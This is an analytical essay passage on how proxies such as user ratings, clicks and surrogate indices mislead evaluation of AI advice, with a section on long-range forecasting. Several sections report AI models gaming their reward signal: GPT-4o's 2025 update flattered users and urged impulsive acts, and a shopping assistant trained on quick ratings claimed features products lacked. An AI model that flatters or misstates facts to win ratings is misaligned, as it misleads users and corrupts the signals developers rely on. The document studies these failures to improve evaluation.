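Short-term effects do reverse in particular kinds of experiment, including those that change the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off the parts of its ranking system that penalise low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but rose above that of the comparison group within three months. People evidently click on poor material before they tire of it. AI advice is similar, since a user can enjoy a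 chatbot's reply today and discover its faults later.

These findings are reassuring about most changes to a website, but less so about AI outputs. Companies tend to stop experiments that look bad, so they seldom learn whether an early loss would have become a gain. The "long run" in these experiments is also only months, and they usually measure an outcome that matters to the company, such as whether people keep using the service. If the user who was thinking of leaving her job still talks to the chatbot every day a year later, the company will count that as a success, even if she does so because she is unhappy.

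Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement among experts that it is often hard to find a better proxy for a late outcome than an early measurement of the same outcome. An evaluator who wants to know whether a user will be glad of some advice after five years should therefore ask her after six months whether she is glad of it, instead of counting her messages. The experts also trust proxies more when companies have learned them from past experiments than when they have only observed a correlation. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service heavily both this week and next year, so a company that relies on observation will overestimate the long-term benefit of changes that raise use this week. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such hidden common causes can lead a company to choose changes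 that raise short-term use and lower long-term retention.

A proxy that predicts well can still be very useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company that had to choose which customers to target. The researchers could not distinguish the effect estimated by a surrogate index after one month of data from the effect estimated from 18 months of actual revenue. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did no better than the company's existing policy. But the researchers could check the index's accuracy only because they had waited the 18 months.

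### Why optimising a proxy weakens it

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Selection is part of the reason. If a rating reflects a reply's real benefit plus an equal amount of random error, a developer who picks the highest-rated replies gets only about half the benefit the ratings imply, because random error raised many of those ratings.

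Optimisation can also find ways to raise a proxy that were rare when people tested it. Suppose a reply contains some amount of useful information, q, and some amount of flattery, f, and that

rating = q + 2f, and benefit = q − f.

Suppose too that an untrained model's replies vary mostly in how useful they are, with a standard deviation of 3 for q and 1 for f. The correlation between rating and benefit is then 0.61, and a developer who studied these replies would reasonably conclude that ratings are a fair proxy. But if training can add a unit of flattery just as easily as a unit of information, it will add flattery, because that raises the rating twice as much. Ten units of flattery raise the rating by 20 and lower the benefit by 10. If later versions of the model then differ mostly in how much they flatter, with a standard deviation of 1 for q and 3 for f, the correlation becomes −0.88.

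Companies can do this to themselves without machine learning. An expert at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a team that finds that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after sixty. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises the early figure, but that increase is not evidence of higher engagement after sixty days.

In a shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues scored each shopper on how well the purchase had actually turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the shopper paid. As one assistant was trained on end-of-chat ratings, its ratings rose but this true score fell. Among human shoppers, the true score averaged −0.16 for that assistant and 0.43 for an assistant trained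 with hindsight. People's first ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant correlated with their true scores, but there was no significant correlation for the other assistant. Training on end-of-chat ratings had therefore raised the ratings and apparently left them almost useless as a measure of how well purchases turned out.

### A week of flattery

OpenAI made this mistake with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which looked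 good on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

The clicks were a reasonable choice of proxy because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. They became misleading when training optimized for them, much like the ratings in the example with q and f.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and so did a small trial with users, which measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The trial relied on the same kind of signal as the new reward, so it was likely to have the same faults. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term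 feedback".

But OpenAI watched early use, internal signals and user feedback for two days and decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended, without having to find out whether anyone who acted on impulse came to regret it. It used a second proxy to correct the first, and has since promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when its user trials look good. This is sensible, but it will catch only faults that a tester can notice in a conversation.

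### Showing the judge a simulated future

The better assistant in the shopping experiment learned from a rater who judged conversations after a simulator had shown how the purchase turned out. Liang and colleagues also tried this method with advice on restaurants and online courses, collecting 10,000 training comparisons for each of the three kinds of advice. In all three, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the true score, while training with hindsight raised both.

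The method depends on the simulator not reading the conversation, so the assistant can't bias the simulator's predictions the way it can raise a rater's hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the assistant no incentive to mislead anyone.

The simulator can still reward bad advice. In the shop it only has to look up a feature in a list, but for the user who is thinking of resigning, it would have to invent the next ten years of her life. If it wrongly assumes that people who resign usually find something better, it will reward every reply that leads to a resignation, honest or not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too simple for advice whose effects unfold over several stages. For such advice, simulated hindsight is a forecast, and its accuracy is limited by how well the simulator predicts.

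### Written standards as proxies

A developer can also judge replies by a written standard. A reviewer then checks whether a reply is honest, or whether it respects the user's interests, rather than predicting what it will lead to. OpenAI's standard, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy. After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI planned new safeguards for honesty and transparency, two of the Model Spec's principles, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should care about a user's long-term flourishing as well as what the user wants now.

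These two kinds of principle work differently as proxies. A reviewer can check today whether a reply about a television is true. To check whether a reply serves a student's long-term interests, she has to know whether finished code will leave the student less skilled, and the proxy was supposed to make that question unnecessary. Anthropic's constitution partly avoids this problem by relying on what the person has said. Claude may simply write the code for someone who only wants the code, but the case is different if the person has said they want to get better at programming. The student's stated wish is a proxy for what will be good for her, and probably a better one than a reviewer's guess about her career.

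The shopping experiment gives some evidence that honesty is linked to good outcomes. The assistant trained on quick ratings learned to claim features that the products lacked, and its buyers had more regrets. When Liang and colleagues rewarded outcomes instead, the assistant became more truthful, outside shopping too. It averaged 0.50 on a set of tests of whether models make things up, compared with 0.44 for the untrained model and 0.43 for the one trained on quick ratings. But the buyer in the experiment learned within minutes whether the product had the required feature, and the true score otherwise measured only whether a cheaper suitable item was available.

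For longer periods the case for honesty rests mostly on experience with people, and the lesson of CAST applies. A financial adviser who is honest with clients is usually also careful and interested in them, and some of the benefit may come from the care. A model trained to make only true statements could still leave out the one fact that matters. Stronger evidence would come from a trial that randomly gave people one of two versions of an assistant, one held to a stricter honesty standard, and compared how they were doing a year or more later. A developer would need such a trial to claim that the standard makes users' lives go better, but not to forbid lying, since there are reasons against lying that don't depend on its consequences.

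A standard also has no effect on an evaluation unless somebody measures whether the model meets it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, but the company's pre-release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI concluded that it needed strong evaluations to back up its stated goals. A sycophancy test is itself a proxy for how the model behaves with real users, so it adds another measure that can be inaccurate.

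### Whether forecasts can lengthen the horizon

If simulated hindsight and judgments about long-term interests are both forecasts, their value depends on how far ahead anyone can forecast. Most evidence on forecasting accuracy covers a few years at most. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries or groups was to openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely particular borders were to change over the same periods. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all the answers.

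They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Lewis's forecasting scores, mentioned earlier, use a version that doubles these figures.) The next table gives approximate scores from the straight lines that Tetlock and colleagues fitted to their results.

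| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons, specialists | Nuclear weapons, others | Borders, all forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, and specialists had an advantage only on nuclear weapons. About 23% of the borders changed within 25 years, so giving every border a 23% chance of changing would have scored about 0.17. The forecasters did hardly better at 25 years, though they didn't know that figure in advance. The equivalent score for nuclear weapons is about 0.10, and the specialists clearly beat it.

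This shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which many sceptics would doubt. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, such as national borders, to give forecasters a fair chance. Careers and software libraries change much faster. The samples were also small, the forecasters worked quickly, and 65% of their answers were zero.

Forecasters can use arithmetic to avoid a common mistake in converting a yearly probability into one for a longer period. If an event has probability f of happening each year, independently of other years, the probability that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to about 63% over a century, but some people answer 1%, and others add up the years and answer 100%. Similarly, a maintainer who thinks there is a 2% chance each year that an intruder will exploit the patch should expect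 about an 18% chance over ten years.

AI systems could supply many more useful forecasts than people can if they are accurate enough, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives scores from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions on which lower scores are better. Leading models of 2024 scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when shown the crowd's forecast. Members of the public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a later system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark, though less accurate than heavily traded prediction markets.

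More recent results are less favourable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding that leading models were consistently overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than forecasts based on how often such events happen. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), AI agents answered 287 questions in nine fields using only documents from before each forecast date. On about a quarter of the questions, they did worse on average than a forecaster who always says 50%. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles made models more accurate in some fields and less accurate in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

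Little of this bears on forecasts ten years ahead. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even a forecast it made in its first week is only about three and a half years old. Researchers can't test a current model on Tetlock's questions from 1997, because its training data includes what happened. They would need a model trained only on text from before 1997.

Judging an output also requires a harder kind of forecast than any of these studies scored, because the evaluator must estimate the difference between what will happen after one reply and what would have happened after another. Suppose the user has a 52% chance of liking her work in five years if she resigns and a 50% chance if she stays. If a forecaster's estimates of each probability are typically off by 10 points, and the two errors are independent, the forecaster will pick the better option only about 56% of the time. If the errors are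 mostly shared, with a correlation of 0.9, this rises to about 67%. An AI forecaster as good as the best people could therefore still be a poor judge of advice whose benefit is small.

### How far out anyone can check a proxy

Athey and colleagues could say that six quarters of data were enough because they had data for all 36. They write that the surrogacy assumption has no testable implications when researchers have only the early results of an experiment. Sigerson and colleagues likewise conclude from practice that companies can't validate a proxy without running at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very useful.

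Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices, each checked against late outcomes for one kind of programme, so that later studies can use them without waiting for those outcomes. This would work well for job training, where the programmes resemble one another. But an index from one kind of experiment can mislead badly in another, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that it can go out of date even for the same kind of experiment. A developer who used an index of students' careers from before 2022 would be relying on data from a job market without AI assistants.

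Forecasters face the same limit, because their record on one-year questions is a proxy for their skill on ten-year questions, and researchers can check whether one predicts the other only by waiting ten years. Tetlock and colleagues offer some encouragement, since accuracy fell more slowly over longer time ranges on the subject where specialists already had an advantage at short range. But many old forecasts were never scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that many were too vague to judge, and that a statistic that was reliable when a forecast was made may no longer be reliable when the forecast falls due. Anyone who wants to check a forecast about AI advice in 2036 should therefore write down now exactly what they will measure, and make sure someone keeps measuring it.

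The longest follow-up described earlier for AI persuasion lasted about ten months. A researcher could use its data to test whether a change of opinion after one week predicts the change after ten months, but not after five years. For career advice, she could recruit people who ask a chatbot about their jobs in 2026 and record how they are doing after six months and after ten years. She would then know how well the six-month outcomes predicted the ten-year outcomes for people who took advice from the assistants of 2026. To apply that result to the assistants of 2036, she would have to assume that the relationship had not changed.
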